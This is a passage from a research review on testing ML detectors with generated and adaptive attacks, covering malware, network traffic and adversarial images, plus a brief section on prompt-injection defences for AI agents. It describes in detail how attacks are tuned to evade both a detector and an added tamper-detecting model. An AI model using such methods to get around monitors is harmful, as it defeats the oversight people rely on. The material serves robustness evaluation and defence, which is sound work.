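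Averaged over 1,764 combinations of substitute and real detector, the detection rate was 56.7% for finished samples and 21.2% when the policy could respond to the real detector. Both tests used the same policy and permitted changes. The gap was especially wide for DRMD, a detector that was itself trained with reinforcement learning. When the substitute differed from DRMD in architecture, features and training period, only 4.2% of the finished samples evaded DRMD, giving it a detection rate of 95.8%, but 41.1% of apps evaded it when the policy could respond.

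### Robustness to one attack type

A detector can overfit to a type of attack as well as to one generator. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studied this in AdvDA, a detector designed to adapt to changes in malware over time. AdvDA converts each program file into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Its training aligns the features of older, labelled malware with those of newer malware, for which few labels are available. Li and colleagues used Windows malware from March to May 2024 as the older data. They updated the detector with 500 labelled samples from each month between July and November, and tested it on the following month's malware.

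The two attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD) and MalGuise. PGD is a white-box attack that makes small changes to pixels throughout the image, changing each pixel by at most 2/255 or 8/255 of the full brightness range. MalGuise is a black-box attack that changes the program itself. It redirects some of the program's function calls through added code that doesn't affect how the program behaves, and it uses the detector's score to search for changes that evade detection.

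The researchers set thresholds for false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. To compare the defences fairly, they attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught before the attack. The table gives attack success rates for five of these versions, averaged over the five test months and three thresholds. The last column gives the detection rate on all unaltered malware.

| Attack used in training | PGD, up to 2/255 | PGD, up to 8/255 | MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected |
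|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, up to 2/255 | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, up to 8/255 | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, newer malware only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, older and newer malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, which still succeeded every time. Training on PGD gave no consistent protection against MalGuise, which succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time across all six PGD-trained versions, compared with 12.9% for the undefended detector. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between small changes spread over the whole image and larger changes concentrated in a few places. They conclude that robustness depends on both the model and the threat. A developer who trained and tested with MalGuise could report that the detector still caught about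 95% of the attacked samples, even though PGD would succeed against it every time.

The detector trained on pixel changes of up to 2/255 stopped nearly all PGD attacks with the same limit, but 75.9% of attacks succeeded when their limit was raised to 8/255.

MalGuise's modest success against the undefended detector is also weak evidence of robustness. Li and colleagues found that the same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv. They suggest that AdvDA's image network responds little to small, local changes, which leaves the search with a weak signal to follow. A different search might find malware variants that evade the detector but that MalGuise missed.

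Podschwadt and Takabi found a similar pattern on their smaller dataset. Training a neural network on samples from one gradient-based attack reduced that attack's evasion rate from 100% to 7.8%, but reduced MalGAN's only from 77.1% to 62.5%. Attacks that only removed suspicious features still succeeded every time, though removing features can break an app, and the researchers' threat model excluded it. The test set contained only about 50 malicious apps, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

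### Training against varied or updated generators

These failures all involve training on one type of attack. Some researchers respond that developers can reduce overfitting by using several generators or by updating the generator whenever they update the detector. The evidence partly supports this, but few experiments test the resulting detector on a type of attack that was not in its training data.

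In *SIGMA*, Msika, Quintero and Khomh (2019) retrained a network intrusion detector over repeated rounds. In each round, they trained new generative adversarial networks (GANs) against the current detector and measured how many of the best GAN's attacks it caught. They then generated more attacks with a search method and retrained the detector on both sets of attacks. Part of the detector was a classifier trained to distinguish generated traffic from real traffic, so it was designed to learn the traces that the generators left.

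With GAN attacks alone, a random forest caught 99% of the new attacks in the third round, 18% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth. A neural network caught 100% in the fourth round and 68% in the fifth. With both GAN and search attacks, these two detectors reached 100% in the third round and stayed there through the seventh. The other two types of detector reached 100% in the second round with GAN attacks alone, so the search attacks made no difference to them.

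The large drops show that it is not safe to stop training after one high score. When trained only on the search attacks, three of the four detectors caught none of the GAN attacks in any round, and the fourth's detection rate fluctuated between 0% and 100%.

The result for combined training is promising, but GANs supplied both the test attacks and part of the training data, so the experiment does not show how the detector would handle a third kind of generator. Msika and colleagues also tested the training method only on denial-of-service attacks, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the generated traffic represents plausible attacks.

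Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, repeatedly attacked a random forest detector and retrained it on all the samples that had evaded it so far. They did this separately for three malware families, using MAB-malware, a generator that learns which changes to a file help it evade the detector. The table gives the evasion rates from fresh attacks on each detector.

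| Malware family | No retraining | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

By contrast, ten alternations in the MalGAN experiment brought no lasting improvement. One possible reason for the difference is that Jurečková and colleagues kept the samples from every earlier round, whereas Hu and Tan do not say whether they did. Another is that MAB-malware can make only a limited set of file changes, which the detector may eventually learn to handle, while MalGAN can add any combination of features.

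The number of successful attacks did not fall steadily. For Strab, the generator found 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 new evading samples in successive rounds. For DCRat, it found 155 in each of three rounds and then none. The final evasion rates also come from small test sets. Each family had 250 malicious samples and, judging by the percentages, about 50 of them were used for testing. With no evasions in 50 samples, the 95% upper limit on the evasion rate is about 6%. MAB-malware supplied the attacks for both training and testing, so the near-zero rates do not show that the detectors would resist another generator.

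*CoDeL* (2026) provides a stronger test of the idea for prompt injection. Its developers used the AgentDojo benchmark to train a defence for AI agents against attacks that evolved with it. Without further training, they then tested it on two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence in use, which succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time. Attacks in the first set succeeded 18.9% of the time against the best competing defence and about 42% of the time against PIGuard. Both sets were new to the defence and designed to defeat it, but they also build on AgentDojo, so the test shows less about how the defence would work in an unfamiliar setting.

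McFadden and colleagues tested whether training on varied attacks helps against an attack the detector has not seen. They retrained seven types of Android malware detector for 15 rounds, using either REPLICANT or an older attack called APG, then tested the retrained detectors against both. In this experiment, the attackers had full access to the detectors. APG makes the change that looks best at each step, so it tends to produce similar samples. REPLICANT makes partly random choices while it learns, so its samples are more varied.

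| Attack used in training | Success rate of REPLICANT | Success rate of APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The detectors trained with REPLICANT resisted both attacks better on average, which supports the argument for variety. The benefit was uneven, since APG still succeeded against one of them 51.2% of the time. Rullo, however, interprets the published results for EXE-scanner as showing that a wider range of training attacks did not make it robust to different future variants.

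In McFadden and colleagues' comparison, both attacks copy code fragments from benign apps into malware, drawing on the same collection. To see what happens when attackers gain new options, the researchers repeated the training with half of the fragments. Against the detectors trained on its own samples, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half and 91.3% of the time with the full collection. To find out whether training has produced more general robustness, evaluators therefore need to reserve at least one generator and some of the permitted changes for testing.

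## Checking that generated samples are working and realistic attacks

A detection rate on generated attacks means little if the samples are not attacks. Some generators, including MalGAN, change only the numbers given to a detector and never produce a file. Others change real programs and sometimes break them. Even a working sample may depend on a change that no attacker could make, or one that an ordinary cleaning step would undo before the sample reached the detector.

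### Feature space and problem space

The feature space is the set of numerical descriptions that a detector can read. The problem space is the set of real objects, such as programs, packets and messages, that those numbers describe. Converting an object into features is easy because the detector's software does it, but the reverse is much harder. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain that for software there is usually no way to calculate a program from a changed list of features. Several programs may share one list, and some lists match no program.

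*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from network traffic. A detector may use the number of bytes sent, the number of connections and the number of bytes per connection. The number of bytes sent always equals the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Suppose a hijacked computer makes 10 connections of 500 bytes each, sending 5,000 bytes in total. If a generator lowers only the total to 3,000, the resulting sample cannot correspond to real traffic, because the other two values still multiply to 5,000.

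Changes to a real program also bring side effects. A new function call needs valid parameters and the code it depends on, and these can alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues write the result as

features of the altered program = *x* + *δ* + *η*

Here *x* is the original list of features, *δ* is the change the attacker wanted and *η* is the side effects. The side effects can move the score in either direction, and attackers usually cannot calculate them in advance. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies code from benign Android apps into malicious ones. They had to discard some of the copied code because it raised the malicious score overall, even though they chose it for a feature typical of benign apps.

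They also prove that a feature-space attack is necessary for a problem-space attack but not sufficient. Any program that evades the detector has a list of features that evades it, so if no permitted list evades the detector, no program can. The converse holds if the attacker can produce an object for every permitted list. That condition is roughly true of images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but rarely of software.

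### Four conditions for a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that the designer of a problem-space attack should define in advance.

- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make to the object. Their own attack only adds code.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on a set of tests that both versions must pass with the same results.
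- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this often takes human judgement, for example by asking developers whether altered source code looks handwritten.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that automatic steps other than machine learning do not undo the change. Examples of such steps are compressing an image and deleting program code that never runs.

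The conditions determine which versions of a seed belong in *V*(*s*), the set of allowed versions in the formula for the worst-case detection rate. Pierazzi and colleagues used them to compare earlier attacks and found several gaps. One attack adds bytes to the end of a Windows malware file. The program still behaves the same way, but the attack fails if the defender strips redundant bytes. Another attack adds entries to the file in which an Android app declares its permissions and components, but a defender can remove any that the app never uses.

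How much each condition matters depends on the threat model. Plausibility matters a great deal for a phishing page, which has to deceive a person, and much less for a file that nobody inspects before it runs.

### How invalid samples distort the rate

Broken samples can raise or lower the detection rate. In both hypothetical tests below, a generator makes 1,000 files: 600 work and 400 are broken.

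| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Working files flagged | 300 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Broken files flagged | 380 of 400 | 60 of 400 |
| Detection rate on all files | 68% | 60% |
| Detection rate on working files | 50% | 90% |

In test A, the generator damages files in ways that look abnormal, so the detector flags nearly all the broken files and its detection rate comes out too high. In test B, the damage removes the malicious code. The detector lets most of the broken files through, which is arguably correct, but the test counts them as missed attacks. The detector in test A therefore has the higher rate on all files, even though it misses five times as many working attacks as the detector in test B.

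If the evaluator knows the share of broken samples, *b*, but not which ones they are, the measured rate *m* still limits the possible answers:

(*m* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) ≤ detection rate on working samples ≤ *m* / (1 − *b*)

The evaluator replaces any limit below 0% with 0% and any limit above 100% with 100%. If the measured rate is 95%, the true rate is at least 94.4% when 10% of the samples are broken, 91.7% when 40% are, and 50% when 90% are.

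When running every file is impractical, an evaluator can run all the missed files and a random sample of the caught ones. Suppose the detector misses 50 of 1,000 files, and 45 of the missed files work. If only 20 of 100 randomly chosen caught files work, then about 190 of the 950 caught files work. The estimated detection rate on working files is 190/(190 + 45) = 81%, compared with 95% before the check. The evaluator has run 150 files instead of 1,000.

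Removing invalid samples can also remove whole seeds, so a report should give the number lost. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded two Android malware detectors with every app they successfully altered. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which their program-analysis software failed, because they regarded those failures as bugs in a research prototype. The rate is a reasonable measure of the detectors' weakness, but not of how often an attacker with the same software would succeed. If the software failed on 200 of 1,000 seeds and the other 800 evaded detection, the detection rate on working attacks would be 0%, but the attacker would have succeeded with 80% of the seeds.

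### Checks in use and where they fail

The most direct way to check a program file is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the program does. AIMED, a generator of Windows malware that Dyrmishi and colleagues used, sends each altered file to a sandbox as part of its search. AIMED took 45.3 seconds on average to produce one sample, while a feature-space attack on the same data took 0.002 seconds. At those speeds, producing 1,500 samples takes about 19 hours with AIMED and 3 seconds with the feature-space attack.

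A generated sample may run successfully even though it has lost its malicious behaviour. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started their altered apps on an Android emulator, but they describe this as a smoke test because it could not explore every path through the code. Malware may also do nothing in a short run if it is waiting for a date or for instructions from its operator. Evaluators should run the unaltered seed under the same conditions and compare its recorded behaviour with that of the altered sample. If the seed does nothing either, the comparison can't show whether the malicious behaviour survived.

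Some generators use only changes designed to preserve a program's behaviour, such as adding code that never runs. This saves time, but bugs in the software that makes the changes can still break the program. Pierazzi and colleagues report that one earlier generator broke most of the Android apps it altered, often after about ten changes.

An easier option is to test whether the features satisfy known rules, such as the one relating bytes to connections. Dyrmishi and colleagues applied such rules to samples from four attacks on a malware detector. All the samples from the gradient-based attack PGD broke the rules, as did 98% of those from a genetic algorithm that ignored them. Every sample from AIMED and from a version of the genetic algorithm that took the rules into account satisfied them. But only AIMED had produced files, and a list of features can satisfy every rule the researchers wrote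 down and still match no program. These tests can therefore reject a sample but cannot confirm that it works.

For network attacks, an evaluator can replay the altered traffic against a test machine and check whether the attack still works. This requires a vulnerable target and actual packets, so it isn't possible if the generator changed only summary records of the traffic.

To check whether a prompt injection works, the evaluator removes the detector, gives the text to the language model or agent, and looks for the result the attacker wanted, such as an email sent to the wrong address. One attempt may not be enough because models respond partly at random. A prompt that fails against one model may work against another, so the evaluator has to name the model the attacks worked on. If a person or a second model decides whether an attack succeeded, that judge's mistakes also affect the detection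 rate.

### Whether unrealistic samples can stand in for realistic ones

Realistic samples take a lot of work to produce, so developers would like to use samples that are easier to produce. This is safe in principle if the set of permitted feature lists includes those of all real attacks and the detector is proven to flag every list in the set, because the proof then covers the real attacks too. A detection rate on samples from that set offers no such assurance. The worst-case rate on real attacks could be higher, because many of the lists match no real object, or lower, because the generator may have missed the lists of real attacks that evade the detector.

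Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether unrealistic samples, which are easier to generate, are good enough for training models to resist attacks. In three domains, they trained models on either unrealistic or realistic samples and then attacked them with a realistic method.

- In text classification, the unrealistic attack changes characters within words. The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. Hardening used either the character attack or TextFooler.
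- In botnet detection, the unrealistic attack is PGD, which can change features without regard to the rules of network traffic. The realistic one, FENCE, keeps related features consistent.
- In Windows malware detection, the unrealistic attacks are PGD and the two versions of the genetic algorithm, and the realistic one is AIMED.

The table shows the share of attacked samples that each model labelled correctly. Neris, Rbot and Virut are botnets. The malware row uses PGD as the unrealistic attack.

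| Task and final attack | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic samples | Hardened on realistic samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| News topics, TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Neris traffic, FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot traffic, FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
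| Virut traffic, FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Training on unrealistic samples worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnets, helped somewhat for text and made almost no difference for malware. The two versions of the genetic algorithm slightly lowered the malware detector's rate, to 75.75% and 75.35%. Increasing the number of unrealistic samples from 1,500 to 6,000 left the malware results about the same, and in the text experiments, four times as much training on character changes never matched training with TextFooler.

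To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which the two kinds of attack moved samples, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. AIMED also moved its samples much further than the unrealistic attacks did. In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, which describes the bytes sent from port 443, so training against one attack covered the weakness that the other exploited.

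This explanation is plausible but rests on results from three domains, and the experiments differed in other ways. The malware detector was a random forest, but the researchers calculated the PGD samples on a substitute neural network, which may explain some of PGD's failure. The 95.24% figure comes from training and testing with the same generator, AIMED. The Rbot detector caught every attacked sample but was weak on unaltered traffic, where it scored 63.52% for ranking malicious traffic above benign traffic, compared with 50% for guessing.

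Which text counts as realistic is also debatable. Proofreading software filtered out 87.4% of the successful character-changing attacks but only 7.31% of TextFooler's, and Dyrmishi and colleagues took this as confirmation that character-changing attacks are unrealistic. But spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters, so misspelled text is a realistic attack on a filter that doesn't correct spelling.

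Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, found a similar gap for Android malware. They retrained three detectors on either feature-space or problem-space attacks and tested them on problem-space attacks. The difference between the two kinds of retraining reached 96%, and feature-space retraining sometimes made a detector worse. Training on one problem-space attack sometimes protected against others.

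Measuring robustness in feature space can mislead developers too. Sec-SVM, one of the two detectors Pierazzi and colleagues tested, spreads its weights evenly so that attackers have to change more features. It is more robust than the ordinary version when measured by the number of features changed, but copying one piece of working code can change many features at once. The researchers evaded Sec-SVM with every app they successfully altered.

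### Tests on altered programs that still run

Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings*, studied malware detection for internet-connected devices, using 5,295 programs, nine ways of representing a program and three learning algorithms. Earlier work had reported accuracies above 99% for such detectors. The researchers made four altered versions of each program, two by compressing it at different settings, one by removing information it did not need to run, and one by adding bytes. None of these changes depended on the detector being tested. At least one detector still caught fewer than half of the altered malware samples.

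The same study includes an attack that the researchers could not turn into programs. They altered the graph of how a program moves between its instructions, only adding to it to keep it realistic. Building a matching program would have required the malware's source code, which they did not have. The results for this attack are therefore weaker evidence than those for the altered files.

In *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) chose changes in feature space and then made matching changes to Android apps, using methods meant to keep the malicious functions intact. They report that this reduced the detection rates of four detectors by 91.75% on average, and that the altered apps evaded an average of 36.69 of 60 antivirus engines on VirusTotal. The second figure needs a baseline, because engines also miss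 some unaltered malware. In one of the paper's examples, 39 of 67 engines flagged the original app and 33 flagged the altered version, so 28 engines had already missed the original.

### The 2006 dispute over created viruses

Antivirus testers argued about artificial samples long before machine learning became common in antivirus products. In August 2006, the American organisation behind *Consumer Reports* announced a test of 12 antivirus products. According to Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006), the organisation had created 5,500 new variants from six categories of known viruses. The consultancy Independent Security Evaluators supplied the variants.

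The test was meant to show how products handle viruses not yet on their lists of known threats. Evon Beckford of Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, defended it in Datamation by pointing out that vendors do not update those lists instantly, so products need to predict new threats. This was a fair point about the products. Even Harley (2006), who criticised the test in an open letter to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, admitted that scanners are better at finding known viruses than unknown ones.

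Critics objected to the test on ethical grounds and questioned its validity. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin, a magazine that tests antivirus software, said that the industry had always opposed creating malware for any purpose and that plenty of new viruses were already available. In *Respecting the testing* (2006), he complained that the organisation had not explained what the variants were based on, or how it had made, verified and used them. ESET, which sold antivirus software and had an interest in the outcome, asked in *How Do You Test Anti-Virus For Unknown Virus Detection?* (2006) how the testers could know that their variants resembled viruses that users would meet. Its question was reasonable, because without evidence that the variants worked, nobody could tell whether a product had missed a virus or correctly ignored a broken file.

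The organisation soon drew the opposite complaint. Virus Bulletin's *More ConsumerReports complaints* (2006) reports that the organisation had tested anti-spyware products with Spycar, a program that imitates spyware, and apparently with no real spyware. Spycar was designed to test products that watch a program's behaviour, but the testers used it to judge how well products scanned stored files. A product could fail such a test simply because Spycar was harmless.

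Critics of the virus test proposed using only real malware instead. Sunbelt Blog's *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review* describes testing a version of a product that is, say, three months old on viruses that have appeared since. Developers of machine-learning detectors can do the same by training on older data and testing on newer data. This avoids doubts about whether the samples are realistic, but it covers only the attacks that people released in that period.

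### How real attackers evade detectors

There is also dispute about whether generators use realistic methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics and that security practitioners have therefore given little priority to defences against more elaborate ones. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradient calculations. They also carried out the phishing study that NIST cites, which found only crude changes to images. In their presentation, they report that the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples in July 2022, while NIST reports 4,600. Most of the uncertain samples were simply unlike anything in the training data.

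Another of their cases is Facebook's spam detection system. It has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and the first layers block attacks that arrive in large numbers. An attacker has to get through all four and may not learn right away what worked. A test of a single model may therefore count as successful some samples that the full system would stop. In a third case, a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

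None of this proves that attackers never use gradients, and Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they "cannot prove it (yet)". Victims may never discover how an attacker chose a particular change.

More recent work reaches similar conclusions but adds little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders cannot see the model or easily query it and because network features constrain one another. It considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model more practical, but relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for how real attackers behave. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews had not considered how modern detectors change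 over time.

In 2026 findings for the security company ReliaQuest, Jia reports that attackers mostly add AI to their existing methods to save time and effort, for example when producing phishing pages. The findings draw on the company's own incident response work and research into dark-web forums. They suggest that making many varied attacks is becoming cheaper, and that cost may have been a greater obstacle than the mathematics, but they do not show attackers optimising against particular detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is building a tool whose attacks are diverse and carry no obvious mark of their origin.

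Researchers who use gradients can reply that a worst-case test does not have to imitate today's attackers. A gradient mainly reduces the number of changes an attacker has to try before finding a sample that evades the detector. Someone without gradients could in principle find the same working file by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes such an attacker, who tries random changes and keeps the best one instead of calculating which change to make.

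The two positions suit different purposes. An evaluator who wants to estimate how many attacks a detector will stop next month needs samples that resemble what attackers send, including crude ones. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common. An evaluator who wants to know whether a determined attacker could get through can use any search method, including ones that no criminal has tried. Even in this worst-case test, the program, traffic or message that the search produces still has to work as an attack.

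## Testing with attacks built for the defence

A working, realistic attack can still be a weak test if its designer did not consider how the detector works. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against the defence under test. Evaluators can adapt an attack by retraining a generator such as MalGAN, but they often have to redesign the attack as well. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly used adaptive attacks to defeat defences that had done well in their developers' own tests.

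### How an adaptive evaluation proceeds

Much of the research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe how they attacked 13 defences for image and audio classifiers, including the attempts that failed. Their procedure amounts to five steps:

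1. Read the defence's description and source code, find out what it relies on, and list reasons why it might fail.
2. Write an objective, a number for the attack to minimise, that takes account of every component that affects the final label.
3. Choose an optimisation method and run it within the limits of the threat model.
4. Inspect the failed attempts to find out what stopped them.
5. Revise the objective or the method and repeat.

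The objective needs the most care. A lower value should always mean a stronger attack, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations had used objectives without this property, so even a perfect optimiser could miss attacks that exist. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack possible, because its failures are easier to diagnose. An attack on a complicated defence sometimes needs to target only one or two components, but the evaluator still has to run the finished samples through the whole defence.

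One of the 13 defences, by Roth and colleagues, tries to detect altered images. It adds random noise to an image many times and measures how much the classifier's scores change, on the assumption that noise affects altered images more than ordinary ones. Its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

Tramèr and colleagues worked out that the detector's formula adds two quantities: how strongly noise pushes the image towards another label, and how confident the classifier was before the noise. Standard attacks make one of these unusually large. Some drive the classifier to extreme confidence, while others stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image so close to the boundary between two labels that noise can easily push it back.

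The researchers therefore wrote an objective that made the classifier's scores for the altered image resemble those for an ordinary image with a different label. The detector then caught 17% of attacks, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When they averaged this objective over random noise, the detector caught none. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over noise, but with the usual objective, and their attack rarely succeeded.

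### Getting past two models at once

Some defences keep the original detector and add a second model that looks for signs of tampering. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, studied several such systems for Android malware. As before, *f*(*x′*) is 1 if the malware detector flags the altered sample *x′* and 0 if not. Let *g*(*x′*) be the tampering score from the added model, which flags the sample if the score is above a threshold *τ*. An attack that ignores the added model looks for a sample with

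*f*(*x′*) = 0

If either model can block a sample, an adaptive attack has to meet two conditions:

*f*(*x′*) = 0 and *g*(*x′*) ≤ *τ*

An attack built without accounting for the added model doesn't search for samples that meet both conditions, so it can miss them even if many exist. The added model can then achieve a high detection rate simply because the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

Gradient-based methods need scores that change gradually instead of yes-or-no labels. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi therefore combine the two conditions into one quantity to minimise:

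max(*m*(*x′*), −*κ*₁) + *C* × max(*g*(*x′*) − *τ*, −*κ*₂)

Here *m*(*x′*) is the malware detector's score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign", so it is negative when the detector labels the sample benign. The weight *C* sets the relative importance of the two models, and the attack tries several values to find one that works. The margins *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ limit how far each part can fall below zero. The full objective also includes a penalty for the number of changed features.

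Without margins, the attack can select a sample that gets detected. In an invented example, sample A easily passes the malware detector (*m* = −10), but the added model flags it (*g* − *τ* = 3). Sample B narrowly passes both (−1 and −1). With *C* = 1 and no margins, A totals −7 and B totals −2, so the attack, which selects the lower total, selects A. With both margins set to 1, neither term can fall below −1, so A totals −1 + 3 = 2, B still totals −2, and the attack selects B.

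### Re-tests from 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods of detecting altered images. They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, those who knew the method but not the trained weights, and those who knew both. Six methods did significantly worse than their developers had believed, even against attackers who did not know about the detector. Fully informed attackers defeated all ten. Five methods made evasion no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

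One method trains the classifier to put altered images in a separate class. It caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attack was not built to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack algorithm at the defended classifier, the attack succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average.

Another detection method shows why one adaptive attack may not be enough to test a defence. It runs a neural network 30 times with randomly chosen parts switched off and flags the image if the outputs disagree too much. On the digits, it caught 75% of attacks that ignored it and 60% of Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attacks, which combined the classifier and the detector in one objective. They traced the attack's failures to that objective, whose values varied too widely for the optimiser to balance against the size of the changes. When they revised the objective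 to average over several randomised copies of the network, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The randomised method made evasion harder. Successful attacks changed the digits about 80% more than on an undefended network, and the changes were becoming visible to people. Carlini and Wagner considered the randomised method the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined defences that hide gradients. Such a defence can make a gradient-based attack fail by giving it no useful direction to follow, even though successful attacks exist. Tramèr and colleagues describe a technique from that paper for getting around this. The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but uses a smooth approximation of the component that blocks the gradient when calculating how to change the input.

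These papers changed how developers tested their defences. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet using only known techniques, they showed that all 13 defences in their study, which came from leading machine-learning conferences, were much weaker than reported. Developers had often tested with an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

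One of these defences keeps only the largest values in each layer of a neural network, which makes the network's output jump after tiny changes to the input. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks generated against it, and reported that the combination labelled 50.0% of attacked images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the input, and accuracy under attack fell to 0.16%, which is worse than adversarial training would have done alone.

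Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their 13 successes do not give a failure rate for defences in general. Not all defences collapse under stronger attacks. In 2022, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* reported that, among approaches without a mathematical guarantee, only adversarial training and its variants had held up.

### PAD-SMA, a malware defence that passed 15 attacks

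PAD-SMA is a defence for Android malware detection that combines a malware detector with a second model that looks for tampering. Its developers trained both on a mixture of attacks. According to Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, PAD-SMA kept its accuracy above 83.45% in earlier tests against 15 gradient-based attacks, even with no limit on the number of changes, so none of the attacks succeeded more than 16.55% of the time.

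Jafari and Shameli-Sendi built an attack called σ-binary for detectors whose features are all 0 or 1. They tested PAD-SMA in the mode that treats a sample as malicious if the added model flags it. Their attack succeeded 36.34% of the time when it could change at most 10 features and 94.56% of the time with no limit.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi give two reasons why earlier tests of such defences missed these weaknesses. One is rounding. A gradient-based attack may change a feature from 0 to 0.3, but an app either has a feature or lacks it, so the values must be rounded. Earlier tests often rounded at 0.5 or at random. If an attack raises four features from 0 to 0.3 each, rounding at 0.5 sets all four back to 0 and undoes the attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead rank the changes by size and make them in full, one at a time, until the sample evades detection.

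The other reason is that earlier evaluations often optimised attacks too little, running them for few steps and with the same settings for every defence. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi allowed 10,000 steps and tuned the settings to each defence.

The table shows how often different attacks succeeded against PAD-SMA with no limit on the number of changes. CW, σ-zero and PGD are existing gradient-based attacks.

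| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CW, better of the two older rounding methods | 8.25% |
| CW, new rounding method | 36.82% |
| σ-zero, better of the two older rounding methods | 69.91% |
| σ-zero, new rounding method | 79.64% |
| Strongest version of PGD, new rounding method | 79.90% |
| σ-binary | 94.56% |
| σ-binary, ignoring the added model | 3.32% |

Existing attacks already succeeded about 80% of the time when the researchers ran them carefully and rounded their output well. Most of the difference from the earlier tests therefore did not depend on the new attack.

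The last row shows that the detection rate depends heavily on whether the attack takes the added model into account. When σ-binary ignored that model, every sample passed the malware detector, but the added model caught 96.68% of them. An evaluator who ran only this version would have reported a detection rate of 96.68%, but the rate was 5.44% when the attack targeted both models.

PAD-SMA still made evasion harder. With at most 10 feature changes, σ-binary succeeded 94.75% of the time against an ordinary neural network and 36.34% of the time against PAD-SMA. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave the attacker full knowledge of both models. They showed that PAD-SMA mislabels many of the feature lists its threat model allows, but they worked only in feature space and did not build and run the matching apps.

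### Twelve defences for language models

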